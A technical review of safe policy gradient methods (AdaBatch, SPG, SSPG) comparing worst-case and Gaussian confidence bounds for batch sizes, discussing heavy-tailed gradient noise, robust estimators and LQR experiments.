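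AdaBatch allows a separate step size for each parameter. The penalty depends only on the total change, so for a given total, it is best to change only the parameter with the steepest slope. Each update therefore changes only the parameter with the largest estimated gradient component.

Let g be the absolute value of that component and suppose the error in each component is at most d_δ/√N, where d_δ plays the role of ε_δ. Maximising the guaranteed gain per trajectory then gives

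α ≈ 0.158/c,  N ≈ 12.7 d_δ²/g²,  guaranteed gain ≈ 0.041 g²/c

(The theorem as printed gives the gain as 0.16g², without the factor 1/(4c) that follows from the paper's own formula.)

AdaBatch updates only once the error has fallen to 28% of the gradient component, whereas SPG updates at 50%. The difference comes from a loose formula. Papini and colleagues use the gradient's lowest plausible value in the gain and its highest plausible value in the penalty, which treats the length of the update as uncertain when it is known exactly. For a step αg, the gain is at least αg(g − d_δ/√N) and the penalty is cα²g². Optimising this expression would reduce the factor 12.7 to 4, as in SPG. The 2013 theorem wrongly assumes an update along the exact gradient, but the same calculation shows that this does no harm here, because AdaBatch moves a single parameter, and only when the error is too small to reverse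 the sign of the gradient component.

In the one-parameter example with actions between −1 and 1, c is about 530. With Chebyshev's inequality, AdaBatch needs about 165,000 trajectories to guarantee a gain of 0.000077. SPG guarantees about 26 times as much gain per trajectory, mostly because L = 200 comes from a much tighter smoothness bound.

Because the batch size depends on the gradient estimate, each batch's size is computed from the previous estimate. Papini and colleagues suggest instead recomputing the required N after each trajectory and updating as soon as the batch reaches it, as SPG later did. They also describe a version with an empirical Bernstein inequality, whose error has the form a/√N + b/N. This version has no simple formula for the best N, so the algorithm starts from the smallest N that guarantees an improvement and increases it until the guaranteed gain per trajectory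 begins to fall. The step size also varies in this version.

To obtain a range for a Gaussian policy, Papini and colleagues assume that no action exceeds A in absolute value, which limits the range of each gradient component to 2TMAR/(σ²(1 − γ)). With A = 1, this range is 200 in the example, and Hoeffding's inequality gives d_δ ≈ 272, more than twice Chebyshev's 114. The assumption also conflicts with the policy, because a Gaussian can produce actions of any size. If the environment clips extreme actions and the agent computes scores from the clipped actions, the scores no longer average to zero and the estimate is generally biased. If the agent uses the original actions, the scores are unbounded. As a practical alternative, Papini and colleagues estimate the range as the difference between the largest and smallest gradient samples seen so far, which they acknowledge is less rigorous.

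### Guaranteeing a whole run

All the batch sizes so far cover a single update. In a run of K planned updates, each is allowed a failure probability of only δ/K. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) divides δ this way for a different kind of check, which runs both the old and the new policy and accepts the new one only if its estimated return is at least as high. With high probability, Hoeffding's inequality keeps each estimate within ε of the true value, so no accepted update loses more than 2ε. This is practical only if the permitted loss is fairly large. With the constants of the example and 100 updates, limiting each loss to 0.1 takes about 300,000 episodes for each policy.

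For an open-ended run, the shares δ/(k(k + 1)) add up to no more than δ because each equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so each subtracted term cancels the next positive one. However, later updates have to be extremely reliable. With δ = 0.05, the first update may fail with probability 0.025, but the hundredth with probability of only about 0.000005.

Under Chebyshev's inequality, the batch for update k is therefore k(k + 1) times as large as the batch for a single update at level δ. In the example, the first update takes 104,000 trajectories, the tenth 5.7 million and the hundredth 526 million, even if the gradient doesn't shrink. Chebyshev batches would still grow faster than k under a gentler schedule, because any steadily decreasing sequence of shares with a finite sum must eventually fall faster than 1/k.

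With the logarithmic bound for Gaussian policies, the hundredth batch is only 2.9 times as large as a batch at δ = 0.05. The table gives the total number of trajectories for 100 updates, assuming that the estimated gradient always has length 1 and each batch needs only one check.

| Failure probability of update k | Chebyshev | Logarithmic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no guarantee for the whole run) | 5.2 million | 393 million |
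| 0.05/100 | 521 million | 771 million |
| 0.05/(k(k + 1)) | 17.9 billion | 994 million |

Chebyshev's inequality requires fewer trajectories if the user plans exactly 100 updates, even though it depends on 1/δ. With the open-ended schedule, the logarithmic bound requires fewer from the twelfth update onwards, and about 94% fewer over the whole run. It still requires almost 10 million trajectories per update on average to guarantee a total improvement of 0.0625.

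## Treating the gradient error as Gaussian

Each of the agent's N trajectories gives one estimate of the gradient. SSPG, Papini's semi-safe variant of SPG, assumes that the error in the average of these estimates is Gaussian and computes ε_δ from their spread.

### A confidence region for the gradient

Let gᵢ be the gradient estimate from trajectory i alone, so that ĝ is the average of g₁ through g_N. The trajectories are independent, and the worst-case bound ν² implies that each gᵢ has finite variance. So, by the central limit theorem, the error of the average, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution as N grows.

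With a single parameter, this leads to the interval that introductory statistics courses teach. Let s² be the sample variance of the gᵢ. If the gᵢ are normal, the ratio

t = √N (ĝ − ∇J)/s

follows Student's t-distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution because s is itself an estimate. With 1,000 trajectories, the ratio lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 95%, so the true gradient lies within 1.96s/√N of ĝ.

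With d parameters, the sample covariance matrix takes the place of s²:

S = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ (gᵢ − ĝ)(gᵢ − ĝ)ᵀ

For any direction, given by a vector u of length 1, the agent could project all the estimates onto u and compute a t-ratio. Its square is N(uᵀ(ĝ − ∇J))²/(uᵀSu). The largest value of this square over all directions is Hotelling's T² statistic:

T² = N (ĝ − ∇J)ᵀ S⁻¹ (ĝ − ∇J)

IIT Kanpur's *Multivariate Analysis* presents it as the multivariate analogue of t². Rescaling or rotating the parameters doesn't change T², so for normal data its distribution depends only on d and N, and the agent doesn't need to know the true covariance. The quantity T²(N − d)/(d(N − 1)) follows the F-distribution with d and N − d degrees of freedom, whose quantiles are available in any statistics package. Let F be the value that this quantity exceeds with probability δ. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

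(ĝ − ∇J)ᵀ S⁻¹ (ĝ − ∇J) ≤ d(N − 1)F/(N(N − d))

The values of ∇J that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around ĝ, which is longest in the direction where the gᵢ vary most.

### From the ellipsoid to SSPG

The proof of improvement needs a limit on the length of the error, whatever its direction. In direction u, the ellipsoid extends from its centre by

√( d(N − 1)F/(N(N − d)) · uᵀSu )

A script from the University of Toronto uses the same formula for confidence intervals. The distance is greatest in the direction with the largest sample variance, where uᵀSu equals λ, the largest eigenvalue of S. This greatest distance is the ellipsoid's largest semi-axis, and no point of the ellipsoid is further from ĝ. Setting it equal to ε_δ/√N gives

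ε_δ = √( d(N − 1)Fλ/(N − d) )

SSPG is SPG with this ε_δ, which the agent recomputes after each trajectory. The agent stops collecting data once the largest semi-axis is at most half as long as ĝ. Papini suggests finding λ with the Lanczos method, which needs only products of S with a series of vectors. The agent can compute these products from the stored gᵢ without building the d × d matrix.

In the environment with reward cos(a), again let R = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and T = 10, with a single feature that always equals 1. At θ = −0.256 the true gradient is 1, and the variance of gᵢ is 34.3. If ĝ and s² match these values, then at δ = 0.05 SSPG's ε_δ is about 11.5, whereas Chebyshev's inequality with the worst-case variance gives 114. The batch shrinks from 52,000 trajectories to about 530, while the step size and the guaranteed gain of 0.000625 stay the same.

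A smaller ε_δ also allows larger steps in algorithms that fix the batch size and adapt the step size. *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration* (Papini, Battistello and Restelli, 2020) describes such an algorithm and mentions ellipsoidal confidence regions as one way to obtain ε_δ. As in the earlier rule for a fixed batch, the safe step is proportional to 1 − ε_δ/(√N‖ĝ‖). With 500 trajectories and ‖ĝ‖ = 1, the worst-case error bound ε_δ/√N is 5.1, so the rule permits no step. The Gaussian bound is 0.51, which permits about half the step that an exact gradient would allow.

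### Which covariance the formula needs

Papini's thesis prints the error bound in a slightly different form:

‖ĝ − ∇J‖ ≤ √( NdF‖Σ̂‖/(N − d) ) =: ε_δ

Here ‖Σ̂‖ is the largest eigenvalue of a sample covariance Σ̂. The thesis describes Σ̂ as the covariance of the gradient estimate, but it is unclear whether that estimate comes from one trajectory or is the average over all N. The two covariances differ by a factor of N, and neither reading makes the whole line correct.

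If Σ̂ is the covariance of the average, the inequality holds, but its right-hand side bounds the error, and SPG's batch rule needs √N times that bound. If Σ̂ is the covariance for one trajectory, the right-hand side is the correct ε_δ, but the error bound should be ε_δ/√N.

The formula for SSPG above uses the covariance for one trajectory and divides by √N where necessary. (It has N − 1 where the thesis has N because S divides by N − 1, but the difference is negligible for large N.) In the cosine example, a programmer who mistakenly put the covariance of the average into the batch rule would stop after about 24 trajectories instead of 530. The true limit on the error would then be about 2.5 times the length of the estimated gradient, far too large to guarantee even the gradient's sign.

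### Two sources of savings

SSPG differs from SPG with Chebyshev's inequality in two ways. It replaces the worst-case variance with the measured one, and the factor 1/δ with a Gaussian quantile. With one parameter and a large N, this factor is 3.84 instead of 20 at δ = 0.05, and 6.63 instead of 100 at δ = 0.01.

The table separates the two effects in the cosine example. Each entry is the number of trajectories for one update with ‖ĝ‖ = 1.

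| Variance and failure probability | Chebyshev | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound (651), δ = 0.05 | 52,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual variance (34.3), δ = 0.05 | 2,700 | 530 |
| Worst-case bound (651), δ = 0.01 | 260,000 | 17,000 |
| Actual variance (34.3), δ = 0.01 | 14,000 | 910 |

Using the actual variance divides the batch size by 19, but this factor depends on the environment. It is only 5 in the environment where every reward is 1, because the actual variance there is 130. Using the Gaussian quantile divides the batch size by 5.2 at δ = 0.05 and by 15 at δ = 0.01 in any environment.

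Measuring the variance also lets the agent benefit from a baseline, because the measured variance reflects the baseline's effect and the worst-case bound does not. In the cosine example, the average reward per step is 0.59. Subtracting it from every reward reduces the variance from 34.3 to 5.8, and SSPG's batch falls from 530 trajectories to about 90. Papini leaves open whether anyone can prove tighter bounds for variance-minimising baselines.

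The Gaussian quantile matters most when the user wants a guarantee for a whole run. Under the open-ended schedule, the hundredth update has a failure probability of 0.000005, which gives a quantile of about 21. SSPG then needs about 2,900 trajectories without a baseline, compared with 526 million for Chebyshev's inequality and the worst-case variance. However, the quantile lies more than 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, where the normal approximation is much less reliable than near the centre.

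### Policies with many parameters

The ellipsoid exists only if N is greater than d, because otherwise S has no inverse. The deviations of N estimates from their own average span at most N − 1 directions. In every other direction the sample variance is zero, and the data provide no information about the error. A neural network policy with 100,000 parameters would need more than 100,000 trajectories before SSPG could make its first update.

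The same requirement appears outside reinforcement learning. *On Constructing Confidence Region for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) constructs a region of this type for the minimum of a function. The method divides the optimisation path into m stretches, averages the parameters over each, and treats the averages as approximately independent normal variables. It requires m > d.

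A batch only slightly larger than d is also of little use. The factor d(N − 1)F/(N − d) multiplies λ in ε_δ². With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is about 24,000 at N = 11, 57 at N = 20 and 21 at N = 100, and it approaches 18.3 for very large N.

Even with unlimited data, this factor grows roughly in proportion to d. Its limit is the corresponding quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables and has mean d. The bound from Chebyshev's inequality instead depends on the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of the d components and also the sum of the eigenvalues. If the user knows the trace, ε_δ² is the trace divided by δ.

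Papini's account of SSPG does not compare the two bounds, but the comparison follows directly from these formulas. For large N, the ellipsoid gives a larger ε_δ than Chebyshev's inequality whenever

(chi-squared quantile) > trace/(δλ)

The ratio trace/λ is 1 if all the noise lies in one direction and d if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The table gives ε_δ²/λ for these two extremes at δ = 0.05.

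| Parameters | Ellipsoid | Chebyshev, equal noise in all directions | Chebyshev, noise in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 200 | 20 |
| 100 | 124 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,075 | 20,000 | 20 |

With equal noise in all directions, the ellipsoid always requires fewer trajectories than Chebyshev's inequality. Chebyshev's inequality requires fewer when the policy has at least 12 parameters and almost all the noise lies in one direction, which can happen when features are on very different scales. Suppose a policy has 1,000 features, one of them is typically 100 times as large as the others, and the errors in different parameters are uncorrelated. The error in the large feature's parameter then has about 10,000 times the variance of the error in any other, and trace/λ is 1.1. The ellipsoid requires about 49 times as many trajectories as Chebyshev's inequality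 with the same covariance.

SSPG can even need larger batches than SPG with the worst-case variance. The worst-case bound of 651 depends on the maximum length of the feature vector but not on the number of features. If λ stays at 34.3 and the maximum length at 1, SSPG needs larger batches than SPG with Chebyshev's inequality once there are more than about 340 parameters.

The ellipsoid is so large because it has to limit the error in all d directions at once, including those with hardly any noise. At d = 1,000 its largest semi-axis is about 33 standard deviations long, although a normal error along that axis alone exceeds 1.96 standard deviations only 5% of the time. The proof of improvement needs only the total length of the error, and normality allows a tighter bound on it. If the error is normal and its covariance is known, a standard inequality for Gaussian vectors gives

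ε_δ = √trace + √( 2λ ln(1/δ) )

At δ = 0.05 and d = 1,000, the corresponding value of ε_δ²/λ is about 12 with all the noise in one direction and 1,160 with equal noise in all directions. The formula also doesn't require inverting S. But an agent would still have to estimate the trace and λ from the sample, and the formula, unlike the F-distribution, doesn't account for estimation error.

### What SSPG still guarantees

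Because L is still a rigorous bound, SPG's guaranteed gain of ‖ĝ‖²/(8L) also holds for SSPG whenever the error is at most ε_δ/√N. Only the probability of meeting this condition depends on the Gaussian approximation.

A step size of 1/(2L) also leaves some margin for error. An update can lower performance only if the error is more than three quarters as long as ĝ, and the stopping rule aims to keep it below half the length of ĝ. For one parameter, a normal error and a large batch of fixed size, the probability of an error large enough to lower performance is at most 0.3% when δ = 0.05. So in most of the permitted 5% of cases, performance still rises, but by less than the guaranteed amount. Doubling the step size to 1/L removes this margin.

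The F-distribution applies to a batch size chosen in advance, but SSPG, like SPG, checks its stopping rule after every trajectory. SPG may stop because ĝ is misleadingly long, and SSPG may also stop because λ happens to be too small. Papini acknowledges that a rigorous analysis of the loop would need further arguments and possibly a failure probability that shrinks from check to check. If check i may fail with probability δ/(i(i + 1)), SSPG needs about 4,900 trajectories in the cosine example instead of 530. It needs only 1,600 if it checks less often, after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 trajectories.

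If the gᵢ were normal and the batch size were fixed in advance, the ellipsoid would contain the true gradient with probability exactly 1 − δ. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University's *Applied Multivariate Analysis* (2005) state the normality assumption alongside the F-distribution result and raise the question of robustness. For policy gradients the assumption is generally false, because each gᵢ is a sum of products of rewards and scores. The probability therefore only approaches 1 − δ as N grows, and the central limit theorem does not give the number of trajectories needed in a given environment.

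## When the Gaussian assumption fails

The probability that SSPG's confidence region excludes the true gradient can exceed δ. This can happen because rare, extreme trajectories keep the distribution of the average of the gᵢ far from normal, or because the stopping rule makes the batch size depend on the data.

### What the central limit theorem leaves open

The central limit theorem gives no error bound for a finite N, but the Berry–Esseen theorem, from the early 1940s, does. For a single parameter, let v be the standard deviation of gᵢ, and let q be the average of |gᵢ − ∇J|³ divided by v³. Then, for every x,

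| P( √N(ĝ − ∇J)/v ≤ x ) − Φ(x) | ≤ 0.48 q/√N

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. This version uses the true v. Versions for t-ratios, which use the sample's standard deviation, have larger constants.

The ratio q is 1.6 for a normal variable and grows when rare values lie far from the mean. For a variable that is constant except for a jump with small probability p, q is about 1/√p. The bound is then about 0.48/√(Np), so it depends on Np, the expected number of jumps in the batch. If the event that matters happens once in 10,000 trajectories, a batch of 10,000 is small because it contains only one such event on average.

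Asymmetry also makes the normal approximation less accurate. Skewness measures it as the average of (gᵢ − ∇J)³ divided by v³, which, unlike q, depends on the sign of each deviation. For smooth distributions, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to skewness/√N, or faster, like 1/N, if the distribution is symmetric. A long tail of bad outcomes with no matching tail of good ones is therefore especially harmful.

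The Berry–Esseen bound is itself a worst-case bound. At N = 100 it allows an error of 0.08 even for normal data, where the real error is zero. It is far too loose to justify the tiny failure probabilities that a whole-run guarantee requires. Under the open-ended schedule, the hundredth update may fail with probability at most 0.000005. With q = 1.6, the bound falls to that level only at about 23 billion trajectories.

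### A rare disaster

Suppose the return of a robot's policy is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, except that with probability 0.001 the robot destroys something and the return is −1,000. The true mean is then −0.001.

About 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no disaster. In those batches, the sample mean is about 1 and the nominal 95% interval runs from about 0.98 to 1.02, missing the true mean by roughly 100 standard errors. Coverage, the fraction of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, is therefore below 10%. If the old controller always earns 0.5, a test based on this interval would approve the new policy about nine times out of ten.

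The table shows how the interval improves with more data. A correct 95% interval would lie entirely above the true mean in 2.5% of batches and entirely below it in another 2.5%. The last column gives the half-width of Hoeffding's interval when returns are known to lie between −1,000 and 1.5.

| Episodes | No disaster in batch | Gaussian interval too high | Gaussian interval too low | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
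| 100 | 90% | 90% | almost never | ±136 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 0.06% | ±43 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 6.7% | 0.7% | ±14 |
| 100,000 | almost never | 3.7% | 1.8% | ±4.3 |

Even after 100,000 episodes, when the total error rate is close to 5%, the interval is too optimistic twice as often as it is too pessimistic.

Hoeffding's interval is valid at every sample size, but at ±136 it is too wide to distinguish a return of 1 from a return of 0. Narrowing it to ±1 takes about 1.8 million episodes. The empirical Bernstein inequality hardly helps, giving about ±103 for a batch of 100 episodes without a disaster. Almost all of that width comes from the term that depends on the range.

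Every valid interval needs some information from outside the sample, such as the range of possible values. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) cites a result of Bahadur and Savage that methods valid at finite sample sizes need stronger assumptions about tails or moments than methods based on the central limit theorem. The Gaussian heuristic avoids those stronger assumptions by treating the sample's spread as the true spread. It is therefore least reliable for rare, large harms, which are often the ones a safety method is meant to prevent.

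Gradient estimates can also mislead when a sample contains no rare failures. In a task with one action per episode, a policy draws a speed from a normal distribution with mean θ = 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward equals the speed, except that speeds above 3.09, which have probability 0.001, cause a crash and a reward of −1,000. The true gradient is −2.38, so θ should fall. But in episodes without a crash, the gradient estimates average +0.99 because going faster earns more.

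If the estimates in a crash-free batch match their averages, SSPG stops collecting data after about 32 trajectories. About 97% of batches of that size contain no crash, so nearly every update raises θ and makes crashes more likely. When a crash occurs early, it inflates the sample variance so much that SSPG collects about 31,000 trajectories before making one update in the right direction. With R = 1,000, the smoothness constant limits a typical wrong update to a change of 0.00025 in θ, but most of these errors are in the same direction, so they add up. SPG with Chebyshev's inequality would collect about 14 million trajectories before its first update.

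### Measurements of gradient noise

How common heavy tails are in practice depends on whether researchers measured single samples or batch averages. A batch average can still be nearly normal when single samples have heavy tails. If the batch averages themselves have heavy tails, the normal approximation from the central limit theorem is not yet accurate at that batch size.

The classic measurement was made on PPO, a widely used deep policy gradient method that reuses each batch for several updates. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) trained PPO on eight simulated robot tasks with 30 random seeds each. They froze the networks at intervals and recorded the gradient for each of the 64 state–action pairs in a batch. They then computed the kurtosis of the gradients' lengths, which is the average fourth power of the deviation from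 the mean divided by the squared variance, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Each gradient covered a single state–action pair, a smaller sample than SSPG's gᵢ, which covers a whole trajectory.

Kurtosis rose during training. For the first update on each new batch, Garg and colleagues traced the rise to the advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than a second network, the critic, had predicted. The gradients divided by the advantages had light tails throughout. Almost all the outliers were negative advantages, from actions that turned out much worse than predicted. On later updates with the same batch, the ratios between new and old action probabilities made the tails heavier.

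The sample kurtosis of 64 values cannot exceed about 62. A single extreme gradient among the 64 is enough to reach that limit, no matter how extreme it is, so these measurements can show that the tails grew but not how heavy they became.

In *Trust What Repeats*, Dang and Edelkamp (2026) used a much larger sample of 65,536 simulated episodes, each 64 steps long. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to follow recorded human motions, and computed gradients by differentiating through a learned model of the physics instead of multiplying rewards by scores. Of the gradients with respect to the actions, 88% were shorter than three times the median length. The 0.45% longer than 30 times the median accounted for 22% of the summed lengths and 99% of the summed squared lengths.

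A distribution like this would be dangerous for SSPG because the sample covariance uses squared deviations, so the rare extreme gradients contribute most of the variance. About 64% of batches of 100 episodes would contain none of them. In those batches, the sample variance would be around 1% of the true variance, and the confidence region would be about a tenth of its proper width.

In theory, the Gaussian assumption is easier to justify in SSPG's own setting. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) covers tasks like the LQR, where the dynamics and rewards are polynomials and the policy is Gaussian. Its proof writes each REINFORCE estimate as a polynomial in normally distributed noise, so all the estimate's moments are finite and the Berry–Esseen theorem applies. The skewness can still be large. For example, the square of a standard normal variable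 has a skewness of about 2.8, and the fourth power has a skewness of about 10.

In reinforcement learning for language models, each action is a token (roughly a word or part of one). *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured the gradients of single tokens and found that their length is roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. Improbable tokens therefore dominate an update even after averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens. But one minus a probability never exceeds 1, so this factor alone does not create a heavy tail.

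Rare successes cause a problem similar to that of rare disasters. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1 and only one answer in the group is correct, the part of the update that reinforces success comes from that answer alone. In a group of eight, the correct answer gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of groups of this size contain no success and contribute no gradient.

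*How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports an extreme case at the level of whole batches. In a few GRPO runs with a fine-tuning method that shares one small set of trained parameters across the whole network, the norm of the batch gradient jumped to between 100 and 10¹¹. One run's reward fell from 0.59 to 0.01. Rounding error made two calculations of the same token's probability disagree, and the ratio between them for a single token could dominate the batch. A confidence region based on sampling error does not account for this kind of failure.

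Outside reinforcement learning, two papers from 2026 found heavy tails in batch averages. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* measured them while training a small language model on web text, and *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* measured them while fine-tuning larger models to answer questions. The first paper's estimates of tail heaviness need some caution because they follow a 2019 method by Simsekli and colleagues. Garg and colleagues found that existing estimators of this kind can mistake a normal distribution for a very heavy-tailed one if its noise lies in only a few directions.

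None of these measurements concerns averages of GPOMDP estimates over N whole trajectories, which SSPG treats as normally distributed. They give good reason to check that assumption in each task, especially with neural network policies, but they don't show how often SSPG's region misses.

### Stopping when the data look sufficient

Checking the stopping rule after every trajectory would make SSPG's region unreliable even if the data were normal. If a user recomputes a nominal 95% interval after each equal portion of normal data, the chance that at least one interval misses the true mean is 19% after 10 checks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue. SSPG errs only if it stops when its region misses the true value, but misleading data also make it more likely to stop. In the crash example, the rule ends crash-free batches after a few dozen trajectories and extends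 the others for thousands.

According to Papini, a rigorous analysis would require a martingale argument. A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its current one, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Let S be the sum of the first N errors, each divided by v, and suppose the errors are normal. Then, for any number c, the quantity exp(cS − c²N/2) is a martingale that starts at 1. An average of such quantities over many values of c is one too. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Averaging over normally distributed c with variance 1/N₀ and solving for the error gives the interval

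ĝ ± (v/√N) · √( 2(1 + N₀/N) ln( √(1 + N/N₀)/δ ) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, this interval contains the true gradient at every N simultaneously, including the N at which the agent stops. These intervals form a confidence sequence. The user chooses N₀ in advance to make the intervals narrowest near the expected batch size.

This repair widens the interval. At δ = 0.05, the factor that multiplies v/√N is at least 3.04, compared with 1.96 for a fixed batch size. It reaches that minimum at N ≈ 8N₀, where the interval is 55% wider and offsetting the extra width takes 2.4 times as much data. In the cosine example, SSPG would stop after about 1,260 trajectories instead of 530. The cruder repair, which divides δ among the checks after every trajectory, required about 4,900.

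In practice the user doesn't know v. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) justifies replacing it with the sample standard deviation if the agent collects a large batch before the first check. This fixes the stopping problem but still relies on a normal approximation.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith reduce the width by giving up validity beyond a fixed horizon. Their intervals are valid from sample size m to Δm, where the user picks Δ. By a standard approximation, the factor at δ = 0.05 is about 2.84 for Δ = 10. If SSPG checked its rule only between trajectories 200 and 2,000, it would stop after about 1,100 trajectories in the cosine example. If the rule is still unmet at 2,000, the agent has no valid interval left for that batch. The improvement over a well-tuned confidence sequence is modest.

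Some confidence sequences need no normal approximation. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives several that provably hold from the first observation, including one based on an empirical Bernstein bound. Their widths shrink only slightly more slowly than 1/√N. But a version for bounded data again requires a known range, and in the rare-disaster example it would be no more informative than the fixed-size intervals.

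### Clipping and medians

Another response to extreme samples is to clip them, which limits how much any one sample can contribute to the estimate. Clipping bounds the range and often greatly reduces the variance, but it biases the estimate towards the ordinary samples. In the rare-disaster example, raising every return below −10 to −10 changes the true mean from −0.001 to 0.989. The resulting intervals are narrow and valid for the mean clipped return, but the disaster barely affects that mean.

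The harm from clipping extreme samples depends on whether they carry real information. Garg and colleagues clipped strongly negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, and PPO improved on five of eight tasks. They attribute part of the tail to a critic that overestimates the value of certain actions, so clipping removed some error in their experiments. But if a strongly negative advantage comes from a real crash, clipping it weakens the signal that teaches the agent to avoid crashes.

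Dang and Edelkamp tested whether the longest gradients were mostly noise before choosing a cap. They shifted the actions slightly along each gradient and compared the change in return in the simulator with the change that the learned model predicted. For gradients shorter than the median, the typical change was 94% of the prediction. It was 48% for gradients between 3 and 10 times the median, and only 1% for those above 30 times. They then shortened every gradient above 10 times the median to that length. Together with two changes to where episodes start, this raised the average score on unseen motions from 0.953 to 0.967 out of 1, a gain they credit to the cap. The test is good evidence that the tail was mostly noise in their task, but it required a trustworthy simulator, which a robot learning on real hardware may not have.

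Many programs instead clip the norm of the whole batch gradient. This limits the damage from one bad update but leaves its direction unchanged, as *How Low Can You Go* points out about the runs that collapsed. In those runs, limiting the loss of individual tokens with extreme ratios kept the gradient norm below 5.

Median-of-means estimators divide the batch into blocks, average each block, and combine the averages with a median, so that a few extreme blocks have little influence. For vectors, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the block averages. Garg and colleagues quote a theorem by Minsker (2015). With 1 + ⌊3.5 ln(1/δ)⌋ blocks, which is 11 at δ = 0.05, the error is at most a constant times

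√( trace · ln(1/δ)/N )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem requires only finite variance. Chebyshev's inequality for the ordinary average has 1/δ in place of ln(1/δ), which at δ = 0.000005 is 200,000 instead of 12.

This estimator could help SPG, which already has a worst-case bound on the variance and needs only a limit on the length of the error. It would help SSPG less, because the theorem uses the true variance, and the sample may miss the rare events that determine that variance. In the rare-disaster example, the median of 11 blocks of nine episodes is close to 1 in almost every batch. The theorem permits this, since it allows an error of about 5.5 times the constant. The median reflects the disaster only once at least half of the blocks contain one, which takes about 7,600 episodes.

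In the PPO experiments, replacing all three of the algorithm's clipping rules with a geometric median brought performance close to standard PPO on seven of eight tasks, but not above it. In language-model training, *MC-GRPO* (2026) scores each answer against the group's median instead of its average. This requires one extra answer per group and helps most when the groups are smallest. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) also applies robust averaging to the probability ratios, and treats the result as a surrogate objective because the averaged ratios are no longer exact. Proving that such a surrogate improves would not prove that J improves without a further bound on the difference between them.

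## Experiments comparing guaranteed and Gaussian-based methods

Papini and his co-authors tested AdaBatch, SPG and SSPG in three publications, from 2017, 2020 and 2022, mainly on the one-dimensional linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). In this task, the state s and the action a are single numbers, the next state is s + a, and the reward is −(s² + a²) or half of that, so the agent has to bring s to zero with small actions. The policy is Gaussian with mean θs and fixed standard deviation σ, which leaves only θ to learn. The performance J has an exact formula, so they could tell a real fall in performance from an unlucky batch.

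### Fixed step and batch sizes

In 2017, Papini and colleagues began with plain GPOMDP. They set γ = 0.9 and limited states and actions to [−2, 2]. Each run started at θ = −0.55, close to the optimum of −0.59, and lasted one million trajectories. The table gives the percentage of updates that did not lower J when σ = 1.

| Step size | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 24% | 37% | 50% |
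| 0.0001 | 100% | 27% | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 99.9% | 39% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 100% | 86% |

As expected, short steps and large batches were safest. The 24% in the first row is odd because even updates in random directions would raise J about half the time. The likely reason is that the formula for J allows states and actions of any size, while the simulation clips them, which can shift the best value of θ. An agent with accurate gradient estimates would then move past −0.59 towards the optimum of the clipped task, and every further update would lower J as calculated by the formula.

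The results fit this explanation. About 24 updates raised J with a step size of 0.001 and N = 10,000, and about 270 updates did with a step size of 0.0001 and N = 1,000, so θ had moved roughly the same distance in both runs. The setting that had scored 24% scored 96% at σ = 0.5, where the simulation clips far fewer actions.

### AdaBatch with a meaningless δ

Papini and colleagues tested AdaBatch with Chebyshev's, Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein inequality. For the last two, they also tried the empirical range of the gradient samples in place of the proven range. They ran each version five times for 30 million trajectories, starting at θ = 0 with σ = 1. The table gives the average return over all trajectories of a run, so faster learning raises the average.

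| Estimator and inequality | δ | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, Chebyshev | 0.5 | −11.59 |
| REINFORCE, Chebyshev | 0.75 | −11.43 |
| REINFORCE, Chebyshev | 0.95 | −11.33 |
| GPOMDP, Chebyshev | 0.05 | −11.84 |
| GPOMDP, Chebyshev | 0.25 | −11.24 |
| GPOMDP, Chebyshev | 0.5 | −10.90 |
| GPOMDP, Chebyshev | 0.75 | −10.71 |
| GPOMDP, Chebyshev | 0.95 | −10.61 |
| GPOMDP, Hoeffding | 0.95 | −11.91 |
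| GPOMDP, Bernstein | 0.95 | −10.22 |
| GPOMDP, Hoeffding, empirical range | 0.95 | −9.86 |
| GPOMDP, Bernstein, empirical range | 0.95 | −9.66 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.001. Every entry is better than −13.21, the optimal J from the formula, because these returns come from the clipped simulation, so the entries can be compared only with each other.

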